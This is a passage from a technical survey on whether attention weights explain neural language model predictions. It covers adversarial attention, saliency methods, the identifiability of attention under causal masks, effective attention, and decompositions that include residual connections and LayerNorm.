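In one negative film review, the model gave a high weight to "waste". The search found weights that emphasised "was" instead, yet the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the weights changed this probability by a median of 0.006. Jain and Wallace conclude that neither heat map can show what was responsible for the output. They found such alternative weights for many texts in every dataset, but less often when the model had diagnosed diabetes, where a few words probably determine the diagnosis.

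Wiegreffe and Pinter object that no model produced these weights. An LSTM computes its weights from the same vectors that it averages, and training adjusts both together. Jain and Wallace cut this connection and picked new weights separately for each text. The model turns an average IMDb review of 179 words into a single number, so it would be surprising if only one set of weights gave that number. The objection matters for faithfulness because the original weights are still the ones the model used, but it doesn't show that the emphasis on "waste" was the reason for the output.

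### Removing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. They ignored how those vectors relate to the original words. They set chosen weights to 0 and rescaled the rest to sum to 1, so removing the largest of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

Serrano and Smith's main models applied attention to words and then to sentences, and classified questions by topic or reviews by rating. Removing the most heavily weighted sentence usually changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one, but it rarely changed the decision. Across the four datasets, neither removal changed the decision in 84.2% to 89.6% of cases. They suggest that several sentences often carry the same evidence, in which case the most heavily weighted sentence could have mattered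 even though the others can replace it.

They then removed vectors one after another until the decision changed. If the weights ranked importance well, few removals should be needed. Ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight often required fewer removals than ranking by the weights themselves. In all 16 models with an encoder that mixes neighbouring words, the gradient ranking required fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did.

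Attention weights were more useful when the encoder mixed less information between words. Decisions changed sooner in models whose encoders used only nearby words, and sooner still in models without an encoder, where attention ranked importance about as well as the gradient or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy indicator of importance. Their test counts only changes in the top class, so it would miss a vector whose effect was to raise the runner-up's probability.

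### Retraining the adversary

Wiegreffe and Pinter wanted alternatives that a real model could produce. They trained an adversary, $a$, to match the predictions of a normally trained base model, $b$, while moving its attention weights away:

$$\mathcal L=\operatorname{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\operatorname{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b).$$

TVD measures the difference between the predictions, KL measures the distance between the weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts. Unlike the earlier search, this method must use the same parameters for every text.

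They also replaced the learned weights with equal ones. If that makes no difference, the task doesn't need attention and is a poor test of whether attention explains anything. They therefore dropped two news datasets, where equal weights lowered the F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) by less than 0.01.

Finally, they gave the weights to a simpler classifier that processes each word separately. If the weights mark informative words, they should help it. The F1 scores were:

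| Classifier | Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | learned normally | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM | equal | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| LSTM | adversary, $\lambda=0.001$ | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Word by word | equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word by word | learned by itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
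| Word by word | normal LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word by word | adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple classifier did better with the normal LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights aren't arbitrary. It mostly did worse with the adversary's weights, and on SST and IMDb it did worse with them than with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that adversarial weights are not equally good explanations.

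The IMDb column also supports the case against reading attention weights as explanations. The adversary classifies reviews as well as the normal model, even though its weights are a poor guide to the informative words, so good predictions don't guarantee informative weights. The simple classifier also learns from the correct labels, and Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using labels to test faithfulness, because a faithful explanation should reveal a model's mistakes too. The test shows that the normal model's weights mark words that help predict the label, but not that the LSTM relied on those words.

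With a smaller $\lambda$ on three of the datasets, and a similar choice on IMDb, adversaries matched the base model's F1 on all four tasks but had clearly different attention weights. Their average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original weights was between 0.405 and 0.514, where the maximum is 0.69. For comparison, two heat maps that each spread their weight evenly over the same number of words would have a divergence of about 0.41 if they shared 41% of those words. Retraining the base model with other random seeds, to measure normal variation, hardly changed the weights on SST, but the weights for patients without diabetes varied widely.

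Wiegreffe and Pinter weakened the original argument but confirmed part of its conclusion. They say their own adversarial models are a reason for caution for anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation".

### What carries over to transformers

*Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) argues that the debate started from the wrong tasks. When a classifier reads one text, its query is a learned constant, so each score depends only on the vector being scored, and attention acts as a gate that lets some vectors through more than others. In translation or tasks that compare two texts, the scores also depend on a query that varies with the input. The distinction is sound, but it doesn't resolve the problem, because Jain and Wallace also found low correlations in question answering and on sentence pairs.

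Every token in a transformer has its own query, so self-attention isn't a constant gate either. A transformer also has many more weights to read. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so one token can give an earlier token 144 different weights, and a heat map has to combine them or select among them. The causal mask keeps out later tokens, which limits the mixing that spoiled the LSTM's heat maps, but each further layer mixes the earlier tokens again. Residual connections and LayerNorm also affect how much attention contributes. We therefore can't apply the 2019 numbers to transformers, but the finding that mixing weakens the link between weights and words is a reason to expect the same problem in deep layers. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the debate has relied largely on encoder classifiers, and studies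 language models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2.

### The argument for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone would use attention to explain predictions. They observe that the goal is usually to tell a model's developer which input words mattered most for a prediction. Saliency methods are designed for this and typically follow the whole computation from input to output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle.

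Two common methods assign word $i$, with input vector $x_i$, the values

$$x_i\cdot\nabla_{x_i}f(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x)-f(x\text{ with }x_i=0).$$

The left-hand one is gradient times input, and the right-hand one is occlusion. Multiplying by the input matters because a model can be sensitive to a variable that contributed nothing to its output. If $f=10x_1+x_2$ and the input is $(0,3)$, the gradients are 10 and 1, but the products are 0 and 3, which match each variable's contribution to the output.

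Extracting attention weights takes little compute, but gradient times input needs only one additional backward pass. For the stated goal and user, Bastings and Filippova see no argument for preferring attention. They still think it is worth studying what attention heads do.

Bastings and Filippova make a strong case for preferring saliency methods to attention weights, but it doesn't show that saliency methods are faithful. Deleting a word to measure its importance can produce a text unlike anything in training, and the output may change for that reason alone. They acknowledge this, and add that no list of scores for individual words can fully explain a deep nonlinear model.

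### Three formulas for one small model

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, compare the methods on a model small enough for exact mathematics. It has one layer of self-attention, with no residual connection, MLP or LayerNorm. A special classification token attends to the text, and a linear layer turns the result into a score whose sign is the predicted class. With one head, whose share of the linear layer is a vector $w$, the output is

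$$f=\sum_t\alpha_t a_t,\qquad a_t=w\cdot v_t .$$

The number $a_t$ is what token $t$'s value vector would contribute to the score if it had all the attention. An explanation by attention reports $\alpha_t$ and ignores $a_t$. Let $e_t$ be the token's input vector, $W_v$ and $W_k$ the value and key matrices, and $q$ the query. Lopardo and colleagues derive the gradient

$$\nabla_{e_t}f=\alpha_t\Big[W_v^{\top}w+\frac{a_t-f}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,W_k^{\top}q\Big].$$

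The part with $W_v$ reflects how a change in the token alters its value vector. The part with $W_k$ reflects how the change alters the token's key and so its share of attention. Multiplying by $e_t$ gives gradient times input in terms of the token's scaled score $s_t$:

$$\alpha_t\big[a_t+s_t(a_t-f)\big].$$

LIME, a method that needs no access to the model's interior, deletes random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. Lopardo and colleagues prove that for long texts without repeated words, its value for token $t$ is approximately

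$$\tfrac32\big(\alpha_t a_t-\alpha'_t a'_t\big).$$

The primed quantities are the weight and contribution at that position when the text consists only of the placeholder used for deleted words.

Suppose three tokens have scores 0.69, 0 and 0, and contributions 0, 4 and −2. The output is 0.5. Give the placeholder a weight of one third and a contribution of 0.6. Three tokens are far too few for the LIME approximation to be accurate, but they are enough to show how the formulas differ:

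| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient times input | −0.17 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| LIME formula | −0.30 | 1.20 | −1.05 |

Ranking tokens by attention weight puts token 1 first, although token 1 contributes nothing to the sum, and can't distinguish token 2, which raises the score, from token 3, which lowers it. Gradient times input gives token 1 a small negative value because scaling up its vector would draw attention away from more useful tokens. LIME also gives token 1 a negative value, because the placeholder that replaces it would have contributed more.

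With several heads, the result also depends on how you combine the weights. If one head gives three tokens weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another gives them 0, 0.4 and 0.6, averaging ranks the middle token highest and taking the maximum ranks it lowest.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME reveal more than attention weights do. Their formulas support that conclusion, but also suggest using the product $\alpha_t a_t$ instead of the weight $\alpha_t$ alone. This product appears in the formulas for both gradients and LIME, and in this model the products add up exactly to the output. In a full transformer, LayerNorm's divisor complicates such a sum.

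### Correcting the weights

Some corrections change the model. Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, describe work by Mohankumar and colleagues, who noticed that an LSTM's hidden vectors often lie in a narrow cone. Shuffling the weights then barely changes the average. Mohankumar and colleagues added a training penalty based on

$$\operatorname{conicity}=\frac1n\sum_i\cos(h_i,\bar h),$$

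where $\bar h$ is the average vector. Conicity is 1 when all the vectors point the same way and 0.71 for two perpendicular vectors of equal length. The resulting models gave less attention to punctuation, and their weights correlated well with a gradient-based measure. Changing the weights also flipped their decisions more easily.

This removes one known cause of misleading heat maps, but it requires training a new model, so it can't explain the decisions of one already in use. Making attention sparser seems less promising. Saha and colleagues report that in experiments by Meister and colleagues, sparse weights agreed less well with other measures of importance, because one vector could still contain information from many words.

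Other corrections do not change the model. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) score each input token by how consistently it receives the maximal attention across a language model's layers. They report faithfulness comparable to more complex methods, with 22% less memory and 30% less delay. Norm-based measures instead account for the size of the value vectors.

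### Where the positions part

Critics and defenders of reading attention weights as explanations disagree on four points, one of which is whether the weights need to be unique. Critics count it against the weights that others could produce the same output, while defenders reply that the model used only one set. For transformers, algebra can show when more than one set of weights would give the same head output.

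Reading a heat map as an explanation also assumes that a heavily weighted token adds a lot to the output. Those who would correct the weights think the token's value vector has to count as well. An attention sink is an obvious example, because it gets a large weight but usually adds little to the output, since its value vector is small.

Critics and defenders of reading attention weights as explanations disagree about late layers, because a weight there applies to a vector that may contain information from many tokens. Defenders can answer that the vector still mostly represents its own token, which researchers can measure.

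The last issue is how a model responds to intervention. Jain and Wallace, and Serrano and Smith, expected decisions to change when they changed the attention weights. According to Bastings and Filippova, Grimsley and colleagues object that nobody can change attention in a deep network while keeping all its other variables fixed. If that is right, even a change in the output wouldn't show that attention alone had caused the original decision.

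## Whether different attention weights can give the same output

An attention head passes on only a weighted average of value vectors, so later layers can't distinguish two sets of weights that give the same average. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, worked out when different weights give the same average. They call a token's attention weights identifiable if no other set of weights gives the same head output with the same value vectors. Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights was looser because it let the head's output change as long as the prediction hardly changed.

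### More positions than dimensions

Suppose a token attends to $n$ positions with weights $\alpha_j$, and the value vectors have $d_v$ coordinates. Add a number $\delta_j$ to each weight. The output stays the same and the weights still sum to 1 if

$$\sum_j\delta_j v_j=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_j\delta_j=0 .$$

The first condition gives one equation per coordinate and the second adds one more, so there are $d_v+1$ linear equations in $n$ unknowns. When $n>d_v+1$, they have at least $n-d_v-1$ independent solutions. The softmax never gives a weight of exactly 0, so a small enough multiple of any solution can be added to the original weights without making any of them negative. The token therefore has infinitely many alternative sets of weights.

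Suppose three tokens have value vectors with a single coordinate, equal to 0, 1 and 10. The changes to the attention weights that preserve both their sum and the output are the multiples of $(9,-10,1)$. Weights of $(0.3,0.5,0.2)$ give an output of 2.5, and so do $(0.75,0,0.25)$ and $(0,5/6,1/6)$. For the same output, a heat map could show token 1 with three quarters of the attention and token 2 with none, or token 2 with most of it and token 1 with none.

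The number of free directions doesn't determine how different the alternatives can be. With weights of $(0.01,0.01,0.98)$ in the same example, no weight can change by more than about 0.011 before another becomes negative. Brunner and colleagues note that weights concentrated on one token can leave little or no room for alternatives.

### Counting row by row under a causal mask

Brunner and colleagues studied BERT, where every token attends to the whole text. With 512 tokens and heads of dimension 64, each token's weights have at least 447 free directions, meaning independent directions in which they can change without changing the head's output. Under a causal mask, token $i$ attends to only $i$ positions, and any alternative weights must also be 0 at the masked positions. The first 65 tokens therefore generically have unique weights. Token 66 generically has one free direction, and token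 1,000 has at least 935. A causal window of 128 tokens generically limits each token to 63 free directions, however long the text is. With a window of 65 or fewer tokens, the weights are generically unique for every token.

"Generically" excludes value vectors that happen to be linearly related, but repeated words are a common source of such vectors in the first layer of a model with rotary position encodings. Value vectors in that layer don't depend on position, so two occurrences of the same word have the same value vector. Attention weight can therefore move from one occurrence to the other without changing the output, even in a text of five words.

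### Value vectors that are nearly alike

Exact equality is a demanding test, since weights that change the output only slightly may be just as hard to treat as an explanation. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be two sets of weights, and let $u$ be any fixed vector, such as the average of the value vectors. Because the differences $\alpha_j-\beta_j$ sum to 0, subtracting $u$ from every value vector changes nothing:

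$$\Big\|\sum_j(\alpha_j-\beta_j)v_j\Big\|=\Big\|\sum_j(\alpha_j-\beta_j)(v_j-u)\Big\|\le R\sum_j|\alpha_j-\beta_j| .$$

Here $R$, the spread of the value vectors, is the largest distance from $u$ to any of them. The sum on the right is the L1 distance between the two sets of weights, which is at most 2. If the value vectors have length 10 but all lie within 0.1 of their average, even moving all the attention from one token to another changes the output by at most 0.2, or about 2% of its length.

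This bound holds at every text length, so the first 65 tokens can have unique weights that hardly affect the head's output. It also connects the problem to rank collapse, because $R$ shrinks as tokens become alike. But a small change in a head's output can still matter, because later layers can enlarge it, as the read-outs did in the counting networks described earlier.

### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect. Let $N$ be the space of all vectors $\delta$ with $\sum_j\delta_jv_j=0$, whether or not their entries sum to 0. Effective attention is

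$$\alpha^{\perp}=\alpha-\operatorname{proj}_N\alpha ,$$

the shortest vector that gives the same output when used as weights. In the example with values 0, 1 and 10, all three sets of weights that output 2.5 have the same effective attention, $(0,0.025,0.248)$. Its entries sum to only 0.27, and in other cases some of them are negative.

On Wikipedia texts of up to 128 tokens, the correlation between BERT's raw and effective attention was 1 below 64 tokens and fell as texts got longer. In the middle layers, raw attention peaks at the separator token, which marks the end of a sentence or text, but effective attention does not.

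Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, tested this more widely by fine-tuning BERT on five language tasks. They used an image classifier to sort 1,000 heat maps per task by their visual pattern. A vertical pattern means that most tokens attend to the same token, usually a separator. A block pattern means that tokens attend within their own sentence. The percentages were:

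| Task | Vertical, raw | Vertical, effective | Block, raw | Block, effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one text imply another? (RTE) | 27.9 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 32.6 |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? (MRPC) | 31.8 | 13.0 | 3.4 | 25.5 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 27.9 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 29.3 |
| Sentiment of a sentence (SST-2) | 17.6 | 14.6 | 38.5 | 33.8 |
| How similar are two sentences? (STS-B) | 35.5 | 13.6 | 4.0 | 36.0 |

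In the last layer, effective attention gave less weight than raw attention to separators and punctuation on most tasks, and more to nouns, verbs and pronouns. The classification token at the start of the text kept its weight, although Brunner and colleagues had suggested from a single example that it would not. Sun and Marasović recommend effective attention for studying transformers, even though it requires a matrix decomposition for each of BERT's 144 heads.

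The difference on MRPC is surprisingly large, because the two kinds of attention should normally coincide below 64 tokens, and Brunner and colleagues report that texts in the MRPC development set average 58. One possible reason is padding, which fills short texts up to a common length. The mask gives padding tokens a weight of 0, but effective attention can assign weight to them if the calculation includes their value vectors. The same problem would arise with a causal mask if the projection for token $i$ used more than the first $i$ value vectors.

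### Efficient attention

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, object that weights are hard to interpret if they can be negative and need not sum to 1. Their "efficient attention" removes only the part of the weights that satisfies both conditions on $\delta$, so the result always sums to 1. All three sets of weights that output 2.5 have the same efficient attention, $(0.404,0.385,0.212)$.

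Another advantage of efficient attention is that it doesn't change when we add the same vector to every value vector. This addition shifts the head's output by a constant whatever the weights are, so it shouldn't affect how we interpret the weights. Effective attention, however, changes to $(0.028,0.056,0.306)$ when the values 0, 1 and 10 become 1, 2 and 11.

Naim and Asher also claim to prove that efficient attention is never negative, which would make it a probability distribution. Weights of $(0.01,0.01,0.98)$ on the values 0, 1 and 10 refute this. The removable direction is $(9,-10,1)$, and the projection gives

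$$(0.01,0.01,0.98)-\frac{0.97}{182}\,(9,-10,1)\approx(-0.038,\;0.063,\;0.975).$$

The resulting weights sum to 1 and give the correct output, 9.81, but the first weight is negative. The proof works by induction. It drops one token and applies the claim being proved to the remaining tokens. That claim requires weights that sum to 1, but the remaining weights do not. In this example, the first two sum to 0.025.

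One fix is to take the shortest of the alternative vectors that are proper distributions. This vector is unique, and in the example it is $(0,0.021,0.979)$. Brunner and colleagues considered a version of this idea but pointed out that it no longer cleanly separates the weights into a part that affects the output and a part that doesn't.

Naim and Asher experimented on the 2019 classifiers with a single attention layer. When they replaced the weights with efficient attention, the predictions stayed almost unchanged, which follows from the algebra apart from numerical error. When they instead replaced every weight $\alpha_j$ with $1-\alpha_j$, both efficient attention and the predictions changed. But unless the new weights are rescaled, they sum to $n-1$, or 178 for a review of 179 words, so a change in the prediction is unsurprising. Efficient attention is unique for a given head output but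 not for a given prediction, because a classifier can turn many different outputs into the same probability.

### Alternatives that queries and keys can produce

In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) argue that Brunner and colleagues left out the part of the head that computes the weights. A head computes its weights from queries and keys, so alternative weights should count only if some queries and keys can produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter had made a similar objection to weights that no model computed.

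For a text of $n$ tokens, a head's scores form an $n\times n$ matrix whose rank is at most $d_k$, the number of coordinates in a key. The logarithms of the attention weights equal these scores up to a constant in each row, which the softmax cancels. If no choice of constants brings the rank of the matrix of logarithms to $d_k$ or less, the head can't produce those weights.

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier with $d_k=64$ on film reviews. They sampled reviews between 66 and 128 tokens long and, for each one, constructed 1,000 random alternative sets of attention weights that left the head's output unchanged. Every alternative needed a score matrix of higher rank than the head can produce.

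This doesn't show that reachable alternatives don't exist. A random point in a plane almost never falls on a particular line, and a random matrix almost never has low rank. Counting parameters gives a better idea. Score matrices of rank 64 have $128n-4{,}096$ free parameters, of which 64 only add constants to rows. Keeping the head's output fixed imposes $64n$ equations when the value vectors have 64 coordinates, which leaves

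$$(128n-4{,}096-64)-64n=64\,(n-65)$$

free directions. So if the queries and keys can vary freely, reachable alternatives generically exist for every text of more than 65 tokens. Without the rank limit, there would be $n(n-65)$ free directions for the whole text. At 128 tokens, the limit halves the number from 8,064 to 4,032.

The result changes if the token vectors are fixed and only the query and key matrices can vary. In a model of width 512, these matrices contribute 61,440 free parameters to the scores, and keeping the output the same on a text of 960 tokens imposes as many equations. Longer texts impose more equations than there are parameters, so probably no other attention weights give the same output, except possibly isolated ones. One could test this on a trained head by changing its query and key matrices in small steps that preserve its output and measuring how far the attention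 weights can move.

Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest two ways to make weights more identifiable. One is to shrink the keys, which the count supports, since with 32 coordinates per key and 64 per value vector, the equations outnumber the free parameters at every length. The other is to widen the value vectors to the full 512 coordinates and add the heads' outputs instead of concatenating them. Test accuracies for some of their ten datasets were:

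| Dataset | Standard heads, $d_k=64$ | Standard heads, $d_k=1$ | Wide value vectors, $d_k=64$ | Wide value vectors, $d_k=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.803 | 0.884 | 0.877 | 0.888 |
| Relation between two sentences (SNLI) | 0.659 | 0.675 | 0.663 | 0.683 |
| Topics of questions (Yahoo) | 0.616 | 0.695 | 0.688 | 0.697 |

Neither change lowered accuracy on these datasets. But a head with one-dimensional keys can select very little, and if it does better than a standard head, the task probably requires little from attention. So the results don't show that a language model could work with such small keys. With the wide value vectors, weights should in theory have been unique up to about 512 tokens, but uniqueness began to fail at around 380, which Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute to similarities between words that occur together.

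### Many inputs instead of one

A model uses the same query and key matrices for every text, so an observer who can choose the inputs has many more equations. For a single layer with one head and a value matrix of full rank $d$, *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) gives an algorithm that recovers the attention weights from outputs alone. It first inputs each of the $d$ basis vectors as a text of one token. The only token in a text has a weight of 1, so these outputs give the value matrix. The algorithm then inputs the zero vector and all the basis vectors together. This text has $d+1$ tokens, the greatest length at which the outputs determine the weights uniquely. The logarithms of the ratios between the weights give the scores.

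For example, with $d=1$ and a value matrix of 2, the second text consists of the tokens 0 and 1. If the second token's output is 1.5, its weights must be 0.25 on the first token and 0.75 on itself, and its score for itself is $\ln 3\approx1.10$.

*Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) extends this to deep stacks of unmasked attention with one head per layer and no residual connections, MLPs or LayerNorm. The outputs over all inputs generically determine every layer's score matrix, expressed in the coordinates of the original input. This is compatible with Brunner and colleagues' result, which concerns a single input.

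In practice, the effects of deeper layers are very hard to observe when the input tokens are nearly alike. If two tokens differ by an amount of order $\varepsilon$, the first layer shifts their average by order $\varepsilon^2$ and leaves a difference of order $\varepsilon^3$. The second layer then shifts the average by order $\varepsilon^6$, the third by $\varepsilon^{18}$ and the fourth by $\varepsilon^{54}$. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, the fourth layer shifts the average by about $10^{-54}$, ignoring constants. Konda also describes layers that make two tokens exactly equal on every input. One then can't learn anything about the scores in later layers from inputs and outputs, including whether they are all 0.

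### Telling the heads apart

An attention layer multiplies each head's output by that head's block of the output matrix, then adds the results. Cirrincione argues that no later linear map can recover one head's contribution from this sum, and calls the problem head-channel non-identifiability. In BERT, isolating one of the 12 heads would supposedly require knowing the outputs of the other 11, which total 704 numbers per token.

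But in BERT the heads' outputs together have $12\times64=768$ coordinates, the same as the width of the model, so the output matrix is square and generically invertible. Cirrincione concedes this. If the matrix is invertible, its inverse recovers each head's output from the sum. For example, with two one-dimensional heads and output rows $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the sum is $(5,2)$ only if the first head produced 3 and the second produced 2. The theorem as stated is therefore false for invertible output matrices. Its proof assumes that two different outputs of one head can make the same contribution to the sum, which is impossible if that head's block of the output matrix has full rank.

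Cirrincione's numerical check doesn't support the claim either. It changes the coordinates inside each head and reverses the change in the output matrix. The layer's output stays the same to within rounding error, but each head's contribution does too.

A weaker version of the claim is true. The MLP receives the sum of the heads' outputs and the vector from the residual connection, and how much came from each can't be determined from the total alone. This limits what later layers can do, but someone with access to the model can read each head's output before the addition. They still need to consider the heads together, because if one head contributes $(1,0)$ and another $(-1,0)$, both may have striking heat maps although their joint effect is zero.

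Without that access, an observer may still be able to tell the heads apart by using many inputs. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that heads with different score matrices are linearly independent as functions of the input, so they can't reproduce one another's outputs on every text. Heads with the same score matrix have the same attention weights and can be merged into one.

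This separation relies on attention that responds to the tokens' content. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) gives examples in which attention depends only on position and the heads are not unique. Suppose one head attends only to position $p$ and applies the matrix $A_1$, while another attends only to $q$ and applies $A_2$. Two blurred heads, with weights of $(0.75,0.25)$ and $(0.25,0.75)$ on the same positions, give the same total on every input if their matrices are

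$$1.5A_1-0.5A_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad-0.5A_1+1.5A_2 .$$

In the experiments, training consistently produced the heads that attended to separate positions, even though the blurred alternatives exist. This may not hold for other tasks.

### Different patterns for the same task

Training doesn't always produce the same attention pattern. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied strings of nested brackets of two types, such as "[()]", where the model has to predict which bracket can come next. An intuitive solution is for each closing bracket to attend to the last unmatched open bracket. Earlier researchers had seen such patterns in trained models.

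Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can instead attend evenly to all previous tokens. The value vectors of matched brackets then have to cancel out when summed, leaving only those of the start token and the unmatched brackets. The average of these vectors shrinks as the text gets longer, but LayerNorm restores its length, and the MLP computes which bracket to close.

Under certain assumptions, cancellation is also necessary for correct predictions at every length. Suppose each matched pair added a vector $u\ne0$ to a sum $v$ that identified the last unmatched bracket. After $m$ extra pairs, LayerNorm would return the direction of $v+mu$, which approaches that of $u$ as $m$ grows. The output would therefore depend less and less on $v$, although the correct prediction still requires it.

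Wen and colleagues then trained two-layer models with a single head from 40 random starting points on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All of the models predicted the closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy, but most attention patterns didn't match the intuitive solution. They measured the difference between two models by summing the squared differences between their attention weights on one string of 16 brackets. The average was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without them, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. When they fixed the first layer so that it supplied only each bracket's type and depth, the average fell to 0.24, which means that much of the variation depended on the first layer's output.

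If faithfulness means accuracy about the model, a heat map of uniform attention is faithful. It correctly shows that the head averages everything, while the model matches brackets in the value vectors and the MLP. By that definition, Wen and colleagues go too far when they say that uniform attention violates faithfulness because it reflects nothing about the task. The experiments do show that you can't infer a model's method from the task it solves, or its whole method from one heat map.

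On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, trained models whose matched pairs cancelled less well tended to make more errors, and training with a penalty that encouraged cancellation improved accuracy. Some of the variety in attention therefore came from models whose outputs agreed on short strings but differed on long ones.

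## Whether a large attention weight means a large contribution

An attention head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results, so the weight is only one of the two factors in a token's contribution. When token $i$ attends to token $j$, the head adds

$$\alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x_j)=v_jW_O$$

to token $i$'s vector, where $W_O$ is the head's block of the output matrix. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.2, more than twice as much.

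### Weights and lengths in BERT

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the length of $\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)$ instead of the weight alone. They ran 992 Wikipedia excerpts through BERT and compared the weights with the lengths of $f(x_j)$. For ordinary words the two were nearly unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.06. For the separator token the correlation was −0.69, so heads that gave it larger weights tended to give it shorter vectors.

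Clark and colleagues guessed in 2019 that a BERT head attends to the separator when it has nothing to add. The lengths support this guess, because the separator contributes little despite its large weights. BERT also seems to reduce the contribution of common words by shortening their vectors. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while a word's average weight hardly depended on its frequency (0.06). In a German–English translation model, the lengths also matched words with their translations more accurately than the weights did.

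Lengths can mislead too, since they ignore direction. The contributions of two tokens can cancel out, and so can those of two heads. Like effective attention, lengths also change if we add the same vector to every $f(x_j)$. If that shared vector is very long, the $f(x_j)$ all have nearly the same length, so ranking tokens by the length of their contributions gives the same order as ranking them by weight. Subtracting the average of the $f(x_j)$ from each one first avoids this problem.

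### Adding the residual connection and LayerNorm

In a post-norm model such as BERT, the residual connection and LayerNorm follow attention. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) split the result of all three operations into parts.

Let $y=\sum_k y_k$ be the sum, with one part for each attended token and one for the residual connection. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so each part can have its own mean $m(y_k)$ subtracted. The standard deviation $s(y)$ doesn't split in this way, but every part gets divided by the same number:

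$$\operatorname{LN}(y)=\beta+\sum_k\gamma\odot\frac{y_k-m(y_k)\mathbf 1}{s(y)} .$$

Apart from the bias, the parts add up exactly to the output. Kobayashi and colleagues grouped them into what came from other tokens and what came from the token itself, and calculated the first group's share of the two lengths. The average shares, in percent, were:

| What the measure includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
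|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Weights and vectors | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Weights, with the residual connection counted as half | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Weights, vectors and the actual residual connection | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| All of these and LayerNorm | 18.8 | 16.2 |

At each attention step in BERT, most of a token's vector comes from the token itself, although the attention weights alone suggest that almost all of it comes from other tokens. LayerNorm lowers the other tokens' share further. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute this to the learned gain, which shrinks the coordinates where attention adds the most. The divisor can't explain it, because it scales the token's own contribution and the other tokens' contributions equally.

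Tokens hidden behind a mask symbol, which BERT had to guess, took a larger share from their context than other tokens did, between 19% and 30% in the middle and later layers. This makes sense, because only the context can reveal the missing word. The share measures vector length, which may not match importance because later layers can amplify a short vector.

### What a fixed divisor leaves out

The decomposition is exact, but it doesn't predict what would happen without one of the parts. Suppose two tokens contribute

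$$a=(3,-3,3,-3),\qquad b=(4,4,-4,-4),$$

and nothing else enters the sum. The total, $(7,1,-1,-7)$, has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. With gains of 1 and biases of 0, the decomposition therefore assigns $a/5$ to the first token and $b/5$ to the second. If we remove $a$, the standard deviation falls to 4 and LayerNorm returns $b/4$. An output score that depends only on the direction of $b$ would rise by 25%, although the decomposition says that $a$ contributes nothing to it.

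Attribution can also overstate a token's effect. If both tokens contributed $a$, half the output would be attributed to each, but removing either one would change nothing, because the length of LayerNorm's input doesn't affect its output.

For a small change $\delta$ with mean 0, calculus gives

$$\operatorname{LN}(y+\delta)-\operatorname{LN}(y)\approx\frac1{s(y)}\Big[\delta-\frac{\delta\cdot\hat y}{d}\,\hat y\Big],\qquad \hat y=\frac{y-m(y)\mathbf 1}{s(y)} .$$

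Treating the divisor as constant keeps $\delta$ and drops the second term, which is the part of $\delta$ that points along the normalised vector $\hat y$. In a wide network, this part is almost zero for a short vector in a random direction, so dropping it changes little. The approximation is least accurate when one contribution makes up much of the sum or points the same way as the rest.

Direct logit attribution, which Baroni and colleagues tested on GPT-2, makes this approximation, and methods that trace circuits through a network often do too.

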